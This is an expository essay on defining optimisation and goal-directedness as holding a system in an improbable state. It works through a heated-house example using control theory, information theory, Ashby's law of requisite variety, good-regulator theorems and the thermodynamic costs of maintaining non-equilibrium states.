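# Optimisation as Holding Unlikely States, and the Formal Definition of Goal-Directedness

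## What does it mean to hold a system in an unlikely state?

A house kept at 20 degrees Celsius when it is 0 degrees outside would cool within hours if someone turned the heating off. A warm-blooded animal in snow would likewise cool if its body stopped producing heat. Some researchers treat keeping a system in a rare state, against what would otherwise happen, as the core of what it means to optimise or to have a goal. They come from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals, which took shape in the 1940s), the philosophy of biology, the mathematics of systems that change over time and, more recently, AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend).

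The pattern is appealing partly because it might explain purpose without any mystery. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes an old difficulty with purpose in a mechanistic picture, where the cause of a process lies in its past but a goal lies in its future. It is hard to see how a state that does not exist yet could influence anything now. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) replies that goal-directed behaviour needs no vital force, conscious intention or backward causation. Ordinary causes are enough, provided they keep bringing the system back to the same condition. Judging this reply requires precise definitions of "the same condition", "bringing back" and above all "unlikely", and the house is a simple enough case to define all three.

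### The unheated house

With the heating off, a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. This is Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = -k(T - T_out)

Here T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, and k the rate at which the gap between them closes. If the house starts at T_0 and T_out stays constant, the solution is T(t) = T_out + (T_0 - T_out)e^(-kt). With k = 0.1 per hour, a starting temperature of 20 degrees and an outdoor temperature of 0 degrees, the house cools to 12.1 degrees after 5 hours, 7.4 after 10 hours and 1.8 after 24 hours.

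That is a leaky house. Engineers usually quote the time constant, 1/k, which is the time the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size. Here it is 10 hours. John, Vallianos and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating time constants for over 10,000 residential buildings in North America*, took a year of smart-thermostat records and picked out spells of more than three hours when the heating and cooling were off and the outdoor temperature stayed within 2 degrees. They fitted an exponential curve to each spell and found that most homes had time constants of 15 to 55 hours in the colder months. After a day without heating, the house in the example would be at about 4 degrees if its time constant were 15 hours, and about 13 degrees if it were 55. The team discarded spells that the curve fitted badly, so their survey is better evidence for how fast houses cool than for the claim that cooling is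 always exponential.

A second study, *Characterisation of thermal energy dynamics of residential buildings with scarce data*, fitted a model to night-time cooling in 39 Danish homes and found two time constants for each home rather than one. The short one was under an hour and the long one was 20 to 100 hours, which is what we would expect if the air cools first and the walls and furniture follow. A single time constant still works well for many purposes. Omar used one cooling test to find the time constant of a test house at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A model built on it predicted indoor temperature 24 hours ahead with an average error of 2.2%, given the heat pump's output and forecasts of sunshine and outdoor temperature.

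### States, defaults and what "unlikely" refers to

The *state space* of a system is the set of all configurations it could be in, at a chosen level of description. For the cooling equation, it is a line of temperatures. To capture the Danish result, we would want a plane with air temperature on one axis and wall temperature on the other. A much more detailed description could include the position and velocity of every molecule. The *dynamics* are a rule that takes each state to a later one. *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* explains that the rule must give a result for every state, but may send two different states to the same one. Applying the rule repeatedly from one starting state produces a *trajectory*, such as 20 degrees, then 12.1, then 7.4.

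*Default dynamics* are how the system would change if the suspected optimiser were absent, switched off or acting at random. In the house, that optimiser is the heating, and switching it off gives the cooling curve. To see what happens when it acts at random, suppose the furnace could keep the house 40 degrees warmer than the street by running continuously, but a coin toss decides each hour whether it runs. The temperature then varies around an average of 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and is within half a degree of 20 for roughly one hour in eleven. Both defaults are reasonable, but on the same cold day 20 degrees is out of reach with the heating off and quite ordinary with the heating running at random.

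The *default distribution* gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes under the default dynamics. For one day with known weather and a known starting temperature, the cooling equation allows only one outcome. Over a whole winter the weather varies, so a range of outcomes is possible. If the temperature of an unheated house followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of 5 (invented but plausible figures), it would reach 19 degrees or more in about one reading out of 14,000.

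The heated house is usually at 20 degrees, so anyone who knows that the heating works should bet on that temperature. A state is unlikely only relative to some baseline, so an account of unlikely states is incomplete without one. Calling 20 degrees an unlikely state that the heating holds means comparing the distribution of temperatures with the heating at work to the distribution without it. Measures of optimisation in bits start from the same comparison.

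The *target set* consists of the states that a system moves to or stays in, and it is small compared with the set of states the system could start from. For the heated house, it might run from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees. Small sets are easy to find, however, because every reading is rare on a fine enough thermometer. *Defining optimization*, an overview of hard cases for any definition, mentions the resulting worry that one could describe any system as optimising for exactly what it did. It does not consider the worry serious, but it does expect a good definition to resolve it. One natural restriction is to require that the same target set work for many starting states, which rules out a target drawn around the place where a single trajectory happened to end.

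An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby states evolve towards, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead to it. The unheated house has an attractor at 0 degrees, the outdoor temperature. Its basin includes every temperature, so a house at 35 degrees cools to 0 and a house at minus 10 warms to 0. Adding a furnace and a thermostat moves the attractor to about 20 degrees. The new basin has edges, since a house cold enough to freeze the heating pipes won't warm up again until someone repairs them. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations (the search for a mathematical theory of agents), points out in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* that "nearby" and "towards" presuppose some notion of closeness between states. Temperatures come with one, but for other state spaces somebody has to choose it.

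### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory make talk of "narrowing down" exact. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information, so rarer outcomes carry more. *Entropy* is the average of this over all outcomes, and it measures how uncertain one is about the state:

H = sum of p × log2(1/p)

A house that is warm or cold with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If the heating keeps it warm 99% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits. N equally likely states have an entropy of log2 N bits, so eight states have 3 bits. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, use the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each representing five bits. They add that five bits is the maximum, and that whether a real source reaches it depends on its statistics.

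*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)

The last term is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. If the house is equally likely to be warm or cold, a thermometer that is always right has 1 bit of mutual information with the state of the house. One that is right nine times in ten has 0.53 bits, and one that is stuck has none.

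Suppose an unheated house starts at one of eight equally likely temperatures, the whole degrees from 13 to 20, so its starting temperature has 3 bits of entropy. After 24 hours at 0 degrees outside, all eight possible temperatures are between 1.2 and 1.8 degrees. A display that rounds to the nearest degree reads 1 for the four colder starts and 2 for the four warmer ones. The reading has 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of mutual information with the starting temperature, because it shows only which half of the range the house started in. After 48 hours the display reads 0 in every case, and both quantities are zero.

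So the uncertainty about the temperature fell from 3 bits to zero without anyone steering it. Any attractor reduces uncertainty in this way, whether its central state is rare or common by default, so a fall in this kind of entropy is weak evidence of optimisation. The fall also depends on the level of description. With a perfect thermometer, you could still work out the starting temperature after two days, because the differences remain but are too small for the display to show.

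### Reaching, staying and returning

Principia Cybernetica Web describes goals as states that control systems "try to achieve and maintain, in spite of obstacles or perturbations". This description combines several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Much of the disagreement about optimisation comes from people having different properties in mind.

A system can reach an unlikely state without holding it. An unheated house might reach 20 degrees on an unusually warm January afternoon and be cold again by midnight. A temperature reading taken that afternoon would not distinguish it from a heated house next door.

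A system can also stay in a rare state because nothing disturbs it. If the house has perfect insulation, k = 0 and the equation becomes dT/dt = 0, so a house that starts the winter at 20 degrees ends it at 20 degrees. But if someone holds the door open until the temperature drops to 17 and then shuts it, the house stays at 17. Alex Flint's example in *The ground of optimization* is a satellite, which stays in the same orbit indefinitely but shows no tendency to return to it after a small push. Similarly, a bottle cap confines water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise spread through, but does not put the water back if it spills. *Defining optimization* notes that we would not normally call the cap an optimiser.

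Whether a system stays in a state also depends on how long one watches. An ergodic system is roughly one whose trajectories spread through the whole state space given enough time. No state lasts for ever in such a system, and the same overview suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory. That seems right for the house, which keeps its temperature only while it has fuel.

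Returning to an unlikely state is different from staying in one. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system's state while it is running, such as an open window. If the heated house drops to 17 degrees, it climbs back to 20 once the window is closed. Without a perturbation, the heated house and the perfectly insulated one could have the same flat temperature record, however long we watched. Someone would have to open a window, or wait for the wind to open it, to tell them apart.

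However, a system can return to a state after a disturbance even if that state is not rare. If a stove in the unheated house warms it to 5 degrees and then goes out, the house will have cooled to 1.8 degrees ten hours later. It undoes the disturbance through the same law by which it first lost its heat, and most people would not say that it was aiming at 0 degrees. Bedau makes the same distinction in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasting a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is plainly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which plainly isn't.

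One way to respect that intuition is to require both that the system returns to a state and that the state is rare. Heylighen counts only far-from-equilibrium attractors as goals, which in practice means states that last only while energy keeps flowing through the system. This includes the heated house but excludes the pendulum. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies self-maintaining patterns in a simulated world named Lenia. The patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, but the restriction is hard to apply to them because Lenia has no obvious energy variable. The study leaves open whether the shape of a basin could be enough by itself. *Defining optimization* instead counts simple attractors as optimisers, though boring ones. The more serious question for Heylighen's restriction is whether "far from equilibrium" captures what was odd about the pendulum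 or only happens to exclude it.

### Optimisation, goal-directedness and agency

The terms "optimisation", "goal-directedness" and "agent" overlap in the literature, but they can be roughly separated. Optimisation is the movement of a system's state into a small region of its state space. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at an outcome, as each account defines it. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes an agent as something with a boundary, inputs and outputs, and roughly a model of the world, that does something like maximising a utility function (which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it). Under these definitions, a growing tree can optimise without being an agent, which is how Flint classifies it.

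No formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, and Altair lists finding one among the field's open problems. Even people working on the same questions use the term differently. Flint defines an optimising system as one that evolves from a broad basin to a small target set despite perturbations, so recovery is part of the definition. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary from a research group in agent foundations, uses the term for any system whose trajectory climbs a given ordering of its states, and treats robustness as a separate quantity to measure. If temperatures are ranked by how close they are to 20 degrees, an unheated house warming up on that freak January afternoon is an optimising system in Dovetail's sense until the sun goes down, but it is never one in Flint's sense with 20 degrees as the target.

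## How does feedback keep a variable at its target?

The heated house climbs back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window because the heating depends on the temperature. Engineers call this arrangement *feedback*. A *controller* measures a variable and acts to keep it near a target value, and the action changes the same variable that the controller measures. The simplest version makes the heating proportional to the gap between the target and the reading:

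u = K(20 - T)

Here u is the heating, in degrees per hour, and K is the *gain*, which sets how much heating each degree of error produces. Adding u to Newton's law of cooling gives

dT/dt = -k(T - T_out) + K(20 - T)

The temperature stops changing when the heating equals the heat loss. Setting the left side to zero and solving for T gives the steady state:

T* = (kT_out + 20K)/(k + K)

With k = 0.1 per hour and 0 degrees outside, a gain of 0.9 gives 18 degrees. The house then loses 1.8 degrees per hour and the heater supplies 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A gain of 4.9 gives 19.6. No finite gain gives 20, because at 20 degrees the heater's output is zero under the formula, while the house is still losing 2 degrees per hour.

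A higher gain also speeds up recovery. The distance from the steady state shrinks at the rate k + K, so the time constant falls from 10 hours without heating to 1 hour at a gain of 0.9 and 12 minutes at a gain of 4.9. Heating with a higher gain also reduces the effect of the weather. If the street gets 10 degrees colder, the unheated house eventually cools by 10 degrees, the house with a gain of 0.9 by 1 degree, and the house with a gain of 4.9 by 0.2 degrees.

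These figures hold only if the heater can deliver whatever output the formula gives. The furnace in the coin-toss example can keep the house at most 40 degrees warmer than the street, so it supplies at most 4 degrees per hour. When it is colder than minus 20 outside, that furnace cannot get the house to 20, whatever the gain.

### Integral action, delay and Lyapunov functions

*Integral action* removes the remaining error. The controller keeps a running total of the error and adds heating in proportion to it:

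u = K(20 - T) + K_i × ∫(20 - T) dt

While the house is below 20 degrees, the total grows, and the heating grows with it. The total can stop changing only when the error is zero, so if the house settles, it settles at exactly 20. Suppose the house is resting at 18 degrees with a gain of 0.9, and someone switches on integral action with K_i = 0.25. The house reaches 19.2 degrees after 4 hours and 19.8 after 8. At 20 degrees the proportional part contributes nothing, and the stored total of 8 degree-hours keeps the heater replacing the 2 degrees per hour that the house loses. A larger K_i makes the house warm up faster but overshoot.

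Delay is harder to deal with. Radiators take time to warm up, so a furnace under proportional control alone might in effect respond to the temperature of half an hour ago. At a gain of 0.9 the house still settles at 18 degrees. At a gain of 4.9 it never settles, because the furnace is still producing a lot of heat after the house has passed 19.6 degrees, and is still off when the house has fallen well below that. The swings grow until the furnace reaches its limits. If it can supply between 0 and 4 degrees per hour, the temperature ends up swinging most of a degree to either side of 19.6 in a cycle of about two hours. The highest gain at which this house settles is about 3.2, so with this delay and proportional control alone, it can't settle closer than about 0.6 degrees to its target of 20.

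One can often prove that a system settles without solving its equations. The method is to find a *Lyapunov function*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. For proportional heating without delay, the squared distance from the steady state works:

V = (T - T*)², so dV/dt = -2(k + K)(T - T*)²

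The derivative is negative everywhere except at T*. With integral action, the squared distance from 20 degrees doesn't always fall, because a house that overshoots passes through 20 and moves away again. Adding K_i times the squared distance of the running total from its final value gives a sum that falls whenever the house is not at 20 degrees. The house can't stay at 20 while the running total differs from its final value, so if the feedback has no delay, any positive K_i eventually brings the house to 20.

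A Lyapunov function shows that a state attracts nearby states, but not that the state is rare. When it is 0 degrees outside, T² falls along every trajectory of an unheated house, where T is the indoor temperature. Dovetail defines optimising as climbing some ordering of states, so this is enough to make the cooling house an optimising system.

### How much variety does a regulator need?

Gain and delay limit particular designs, but W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, looked for a limit on every regulator. He described it as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A player called D (for disturbance) picks a row of a table. A second player, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby's condition is that no column contains the same outcome twice, so if R always picks the same column,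 different disturbances produce different outcomes.

Under this condition, each outcome appears at most once per column, so with two columns, at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome. In general, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c different outcomes, whatever R chooses.

For example, suppose eight kinds of weather would leave a house at 13, 14 and so on up to 20 degrees, and the only possible responses are to do nothing or to add 4 degrees. Heating the house in the four coldest cases gives 17, 18, 19 and 20 degrees, and doing nothing in the other four gives the same temperatures. Four outcomes is the minimum for eight disturbances and two responses, whatever fixed amount of heat is added. A heater with eight settings, adding 0 to 7 degrees, could bring the house to 20 every time.

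Ashby named this result the *law of requisite variety*, and he also proved it for entropies. With E for the outcome,

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) - H(R)

The condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. If the eight kinds of weather are equally likely, H(D) is 3 bits and H(R) is 1 bit. H(R|D) is zero because the weather fixes the response. The outcome must then have at least 2 bits of entropy, which is the entropy of four equally likely temperatures.

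*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that H(R) - H(R|D) is the mutual information between the response and the disturbance. This explains why varied responses alone are not enough. A furnace switched on or off by a coin toss has 1 bit of entropy in its responses, but they don't depend on the weather, so they don't lower the bound.

In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits per day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' variety totals 10 million, so the general can counter less than 6% of it, however good the plan.

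Many systems don't meet the law's condition. The unheated house of the previous section read 0 degrees after two days, whichever of the eight temperatures it started at, without any regulator. Ashby allowed for this by lowering the bound to H(D) - H(R) - B when the system absorbs B bits of variety by itself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this absorption buffering, and for this reason rejects a popular stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) raises a similar objection, that in Ashby's examples every disturbance needs its own particular response.

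Ashby's theorem concerns only the ways one can fill in a table, so the bacterium doesn't refute it. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". Experiments can establish how much a particular system buffers, and for a well-insulated house or a wandering bacterium, that may matter more than how many responses the controller has.

### What can one observed bit buy?

In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance perfectly. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd asked how much a controller gains from whatever information it has. They compared feedback with *open-loop* control, which acts without measuring the state, like heating on a timer. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

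ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that feedback removes from the system in one step, and ΔH_open is the most that open-loop control could remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C when the controller acts. In their words, each bit that the controller gathers can reduce the system's entropy by "at most one bit additional" to what control without information could achieve.

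Their simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. Flipping without measuring the state leaves both states equally likely. A controller that measures the state can flip it only when it is 1, so the system always ends at 0. This controller gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the state. With a sensor that is right nine times in ten, both figures fall to 0.53 bits. A controller that could also set the state to 0 regardless of its current value would not need a sensor.

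Touchette and Lloyd's original proof treats the system, the controller and an added environment as one closed system, whose total entropy stays constant. Their follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a second proof. A controller that has just taken a reading is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of states. The reading narrows the range by I(X;C) bits on average, and the action that follows can remove no more entropy than an open-loop action could from that narrower range. An action may remove much more entropy from the narrower range than from the original one, so the proof takes the open-loop maximum over every possible starting distribution, not just the system's actual one.

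This detail makes a large difference. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of eight slots, and there are two levers. The left lever moves the marble to slot 1 if it is in slots 1 to 4, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The right lever moves the marble to slot 1 if it is in slots 5 to 8, and otherwise moves it four slots up. Pulling either lever blindly removes 1 of the 3 bits of entropy. Someone who knows which half the marble is in can pull the correct lever and put it in slot 1 every time, which removes all 3 bits. Observing one bit therefore lets them remove 2 more bits than they could by acting blindly. The theorem still holds, because a lever can remove 2 bits when the marble is certain to be in the half that lever sends to slot 1, and 2 + 1 = 3. With about a million slots in each half, a blind pull removes 10 bits and an informed one removes 21.

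The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) uses a lock-like example to explain why the answer is arbitrarily many. Optimisation here means how much of an arbitrary goal the actor can impress on the outcome. In a one-bit version of the example, if the first bit of an action matches a key bit that the actor can observe, the world copies the rest of the action into the outcome, and otherwise nothing happens. If the rest of the action is a million bits long, an actor who sees the key bit controls a million bits, and one who has to guess it controls about half a million.

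"One bit in, one bit out" is true only against Touchette and Lloyd's generous baseline. Compared with what the same controller could do blindly from the same starting point, there is no upper limit on how much optimisation one bit of information can add. The amount depends on how somebody has set up the system being controlled, so it is awkward to credit all the bits of optimisation to the controller.

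Suppose the house's temperature varies around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. A heating and cooling system that corrects the whole measured gap passes the thermometer's error on to the house, leaving a standard deviation of 1 degree. This removes 1.58 bits of entropy, less than the 1.66 bits of information the thermometer supplied. Touchette and Lloyd show that a smaller correction reaches the bound. In this case, the system should correct nine tenths of the measured gap, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.95 degrees.

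The requirement is stricter for a chaotic system. If every available action increases the uncertainty by at least n bits per step, a controller must measure at least n bits per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

The bound covers only a single action, according to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), and extending it to a long series of actions took further work. It also does not show whether a system reaches its target, because entropy does not depend on which state the system ends up in. A heating system that always held the house at 5 degrees would remove just as much entropy as one that held it at 20. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*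 (2021), and a cost function can penalise distance from a particular target.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

If control requires information, it might also require a model of the system it controls. The usual source for this idea, known as the good regulator theorem, is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a system whose states S occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system, so R is a function of S.

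To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave two different responses to the same state, and that these led to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would reduce the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. Every response it gives to a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep any one of those responses and drop the rest.

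The theorem is much weaker than the slogan. Conant and Ashby point out that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. "Model" here means only that the system's state determines the regulator's response, so even a constant function qualifies. If it were always 0 degrees outside, a heater stuck at 2 degrees per hour would hold the house at 20 and would count as a model of it. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to predict anything or to contain any part that resembles the system.

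Conant and Ashby also call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to regulation by cause. A regulator that responds to errors has to wait for one to occur, so some variation always remains, whereas one that responds to the causes of errors can in principle be perfect. In their example, a cow stands in a stream of icy air, and its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and generates heat before the blood cools.

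That conclusion holds when the regulator has an accurate model of how the causes work. Suppose a heater measures the outdoor temperature and supplies k(20 - T_out), using k = 0.1. If that value is right, the house settles at exactly 20 degrees. If draughts have raised the true k to 0.12, it settles at 16.7 degrees. The proportional controller with a gain of 4.9 doesn't use k, and it would hold the same draughty house at 19.5 degrees.

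The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formulated for linear control systems in 1976, concerns a different kind of model. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, summarise it as the claim that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of disturbances contains a model of the system that produces them. In their version, every trajectory must eventually enter the target set and stay there, whatever state it starts from. A model is a map from the states of one system onto the states of another, such that moving the first system one step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then moving the second system one step.

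Integral action is the standard example. When the error is zero, the running total stays constant, just as a constant outdoor temperature does. The total settles at 8 degree-hours when it is 0 degrees outside and at 12 when it is minus 10, so one could work out the outdoor temperature from the total even though the controller has no outdoor sensor. The proportional controller keeps no running total, and it never quite reaches 20. Integral action also leaves an error when it cannot reproduce the disturbance. If the outdoor temperature falls steadily by 1 degree per hour, the house stays 0.4 degrees too cold, and removing that error requires a second running total.

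This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it concerns the controller's inner dynamics, but it needs stronger assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues find one of these assumptions hard to motivate. Their version also requires the controller to observe the controlled system fully, which animals and robots can rarely do.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement by changing what "model" means. It describes an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. An observer chooses a *good set* of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region that the two systems never leave once in it. For each state of the agent, the observer then lists all the environmental states that can occur with it in this region, and treats the list as what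 the agent "believes".

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, with steps so short that the temperature moves less than a degree each time. The region might pair "on" with temperatures from 19 to 20, and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 21. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the house is between 19 and 20 degrees. After each reading, the new belief is still true and the house is still within the good set. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if it has such an interpretation.

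The drawback of this generality is that some models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and use it to explain why some simple robots perform tasks with no apparent model. They also stress that the observer partly chooses the good set and the beliefs.

The definition also includes no default dynamics, which is a limitation for anyone interested in unlikely states. If it is 0 degrees outside, an unheated house that has cooled below 1 degree stays below 1 degree. If the good set is 0 to 1 degree, a picture on the wall therefore counts as a good regulator of the temperature, even though taking it down would not affect the temperature.

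### Powers's test for a controlled variable

The American control theorist William Powers proposed a test for finding out from outside what a system controls. The tester guesses that the system controls some variable and works out a default, which is how much a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it. The tester then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, the tester looks for an action of the system that cancels the disturbance, and checks that control fails when the system can no longer sense the variable.

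A drop of 10 degrees outside should eventually lower the temperature in the house by 10 degrees. With a gain of 4.9, the indoor temperature falls by only 0.2 degrees, and the tester can see the furnace burning more fuel to make up the difference. The unheated house that a stove had warmed to 5 degrees fails the test because it cools as expected and nothing cancels the change. A pendulum fails for the same reason, provided the tester counts gravity and friction as part of the default.

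The result can mislead if the expectation is wrong. Someone who didn't know that a house had perfect insulation would expect it to cool, and would find that it didn't. The test therefore includes a search for the cancelling action, and in this case there is none.

The test can also correct a mistaken idea of what a system controls. Suppose someone puts a candle under the thermostat, so that it reads 3 degrees too high. With integral action, the heating cancels this change by letting the room cool to 17, which returns the reading to 20. The system therefore controls the reading rather than the room's temperature. Cyberneticians and philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether this kind of control is enough to call 20 degrees the system's purpose.

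## What does it cost physically to keep a state unlikely?

In Powers's test, one sign that a house's temperature is controlled is that the furnace burns more fuel when it gets colder outside. Keeping the house warm requires this fuel, and the second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum amount. Under this law, the total physical entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. Physical entropy corresponds to the number of extra bits someone would need to specify the position and velocity of every molecule if they already knew the temperature, volume and so on. One bit corresponds to k_B ln 2, about 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant.

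A system's entropy can fall as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much. Suppose a refrigerator takes 100 joules of heat from food at 4°C (277 kelvin) and releases it into a kitchen at 20°C (293 kelvin). Entropy transferred is heat divided by absolute temperature, so the food loses 100/277 = 0.361 joules per kelvin. For the kitchen to gain at least that much, it must receive at least 105.8 joules of heat, so the compressor must supply at least 5.8 joules. If the compressor uses 40 joules, the kitchen receives 140 joules and gains 0.478 joules per kelvin, and total entropy rises by 0.117 joules per kelvin.

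The heated house is a less obvious case, because a warm house has more physical entropy than a cold one. The order lies in the temperature difference between the house and the street. If the house loses 5 kilowatts, then every second 5,000 joules leave it at 293 kelvin and reach the street at 273 kelvin, which raises entropy by 5,000 × (1/273 - 1/293) = 1.25 joules per kelvin. An ideal heat pump could replace the lost heat using about 340 watts. Halving the heat loss would halve the power needed. A perfectly insulated house would need no power, but then 20°C would not be unlikely under the default dynamics either.

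The physicist Erwin Schrödinger applied this reasoning to living things in *What Is Life?* (1944). Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, credit him with the informal proposal that organisms must keep themselves in a low-entropy state. An animal does this by taking in food and giving off heat and waste, which raises the entropy of its surroundings.

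### Equilibrium and maintained steady states

A system is in a steady state when the probabilities of its states stop changing. At equilibrium there are also no net flows, as in an unheated house that has cooled to the outdoor temperature. A heated house at a constant 20 degrees is in a non-equilibrium steady state, because heat keeps flowing through it. Another example is a Bénard cell, a pattern of rolling currents that forms in a layer of fluid with a hot plate below and a cold one above.

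Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, calculated the least power that holds a small system away from equilibrium. In their simplest example, two protein molecules are either separate and working or stuck together and useless. Thermal motion favours the useless state, and the cell spends chemical fuel to pull the molecules apart. The minimum is

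power ≥ k_B T × J × ln(R/R_eq)

Here T is the absolute temperature, and J is the net rate at which thermal motion carries the molecules from the working state to the useless one. R is the odds of finding them in the working state, and R_eq is those odds at equilibrium. Suppose the molecules would work 10% of the time at equilibrium. The decay time is how long the working state lasts on average without help. Keeping the molecules working 90% of the time takes at least 3.9 k_B T of energy per decay time. The minimum rises to 6.7 k_B T for 99% of the time and 9.1 k_B T for 99.9%.

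In general, too, the minimum rate of entropy production equals the rate at which the system would initially produce entropy if the control were switched off. It therefore depends on how far the target distribution is from equilibrium and how fast the default dynamics would return the system to equilibrium. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extended the result to feedback controllers and networks of chemical reactions.

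The result assumes that the controller cannot change the energies of the system's states, which leaves out a large class of cases. A controller that can change them can make the target distribution the new equilibrium, using energy once for the change and then holding the target without using more. A spring that pulls a door shut works roughly like this. Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Thermodynamic cost of locally maintaining a steady state*, therefore calls the thermodynamic cost of maintaining a given state "ill-defined" until one specifies which ways of maintaining it count.

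Gopalakrishnan also describes a chain of fluctuating quantities whose equation of motion has two physical interpretations. In one, a hot and a cold heat bath drive the chain, which constantly produces entropy. In the other, the chain is at equilibrium under an energy function that links distant parts of it. Passive measurements give identical results in both cases, so they cannot show whether maintaining the chain's state produces entropy.

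### Landauer's limit and the Szilard engine

A controller that stores its measurements eventually has to clear the store, and that has a cost too. Suppose a memory holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device resets it to 0 whatever it held. The memory's entropy falls by one bit, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least one bit. At temperature T this means releasing at least

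k_B T ln 2

of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. This is *Landauer's limit*, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. More generally, reducing a system's entropy by n bits releases at least n times as much heat. If the memory already holds 0 in 99% of cases, its entropy is only 0.08 bits and the minimum falls in proportion.

The limit is tiny even for very improbable states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living one. Reducing entropy by 46 million bits takes at least about 1.3 × 10^-13 joules. Improbability alone therefore doesn't make a state require much energy to hold. The energy needed to maintain it over time depends on how fast it decays.

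The link between information and energy goes back to a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell. A "demon" watches the molecules in a box with two halves, and opens a small hole only to let fast ones go one way and slow ones the other. One half heats up and the other cools down, apparently without any work. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929:

1. A box containing one molecule is in contact with a heat bath at temperature T.
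2. Someone slides a barrier into the middle, so the molecule is in the left or right half with equal probability.
3. A measurement finds which half it is in, which gives one bit of information.
4. The barrier becomes a piston, and the molecule slowly pushes it towards the empty side, drawing heat from the bath. By the time the molecule has the whole box again, it has done k_B T ln 2 of work.
5. The box is back in its initial state and the cycle can start again.

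Step 4 depends on the measurement, because the operator must know which way the piston should move. The engine seems to turn heat from a single bath into work indefinitely, which the second law rules out. However, the measuring device still holds a record of "left" or "right" at the end. Charles Bennett argued that measurement can be done without dissipating energy, but that erasing the record takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, which uses up the work the engine produced.

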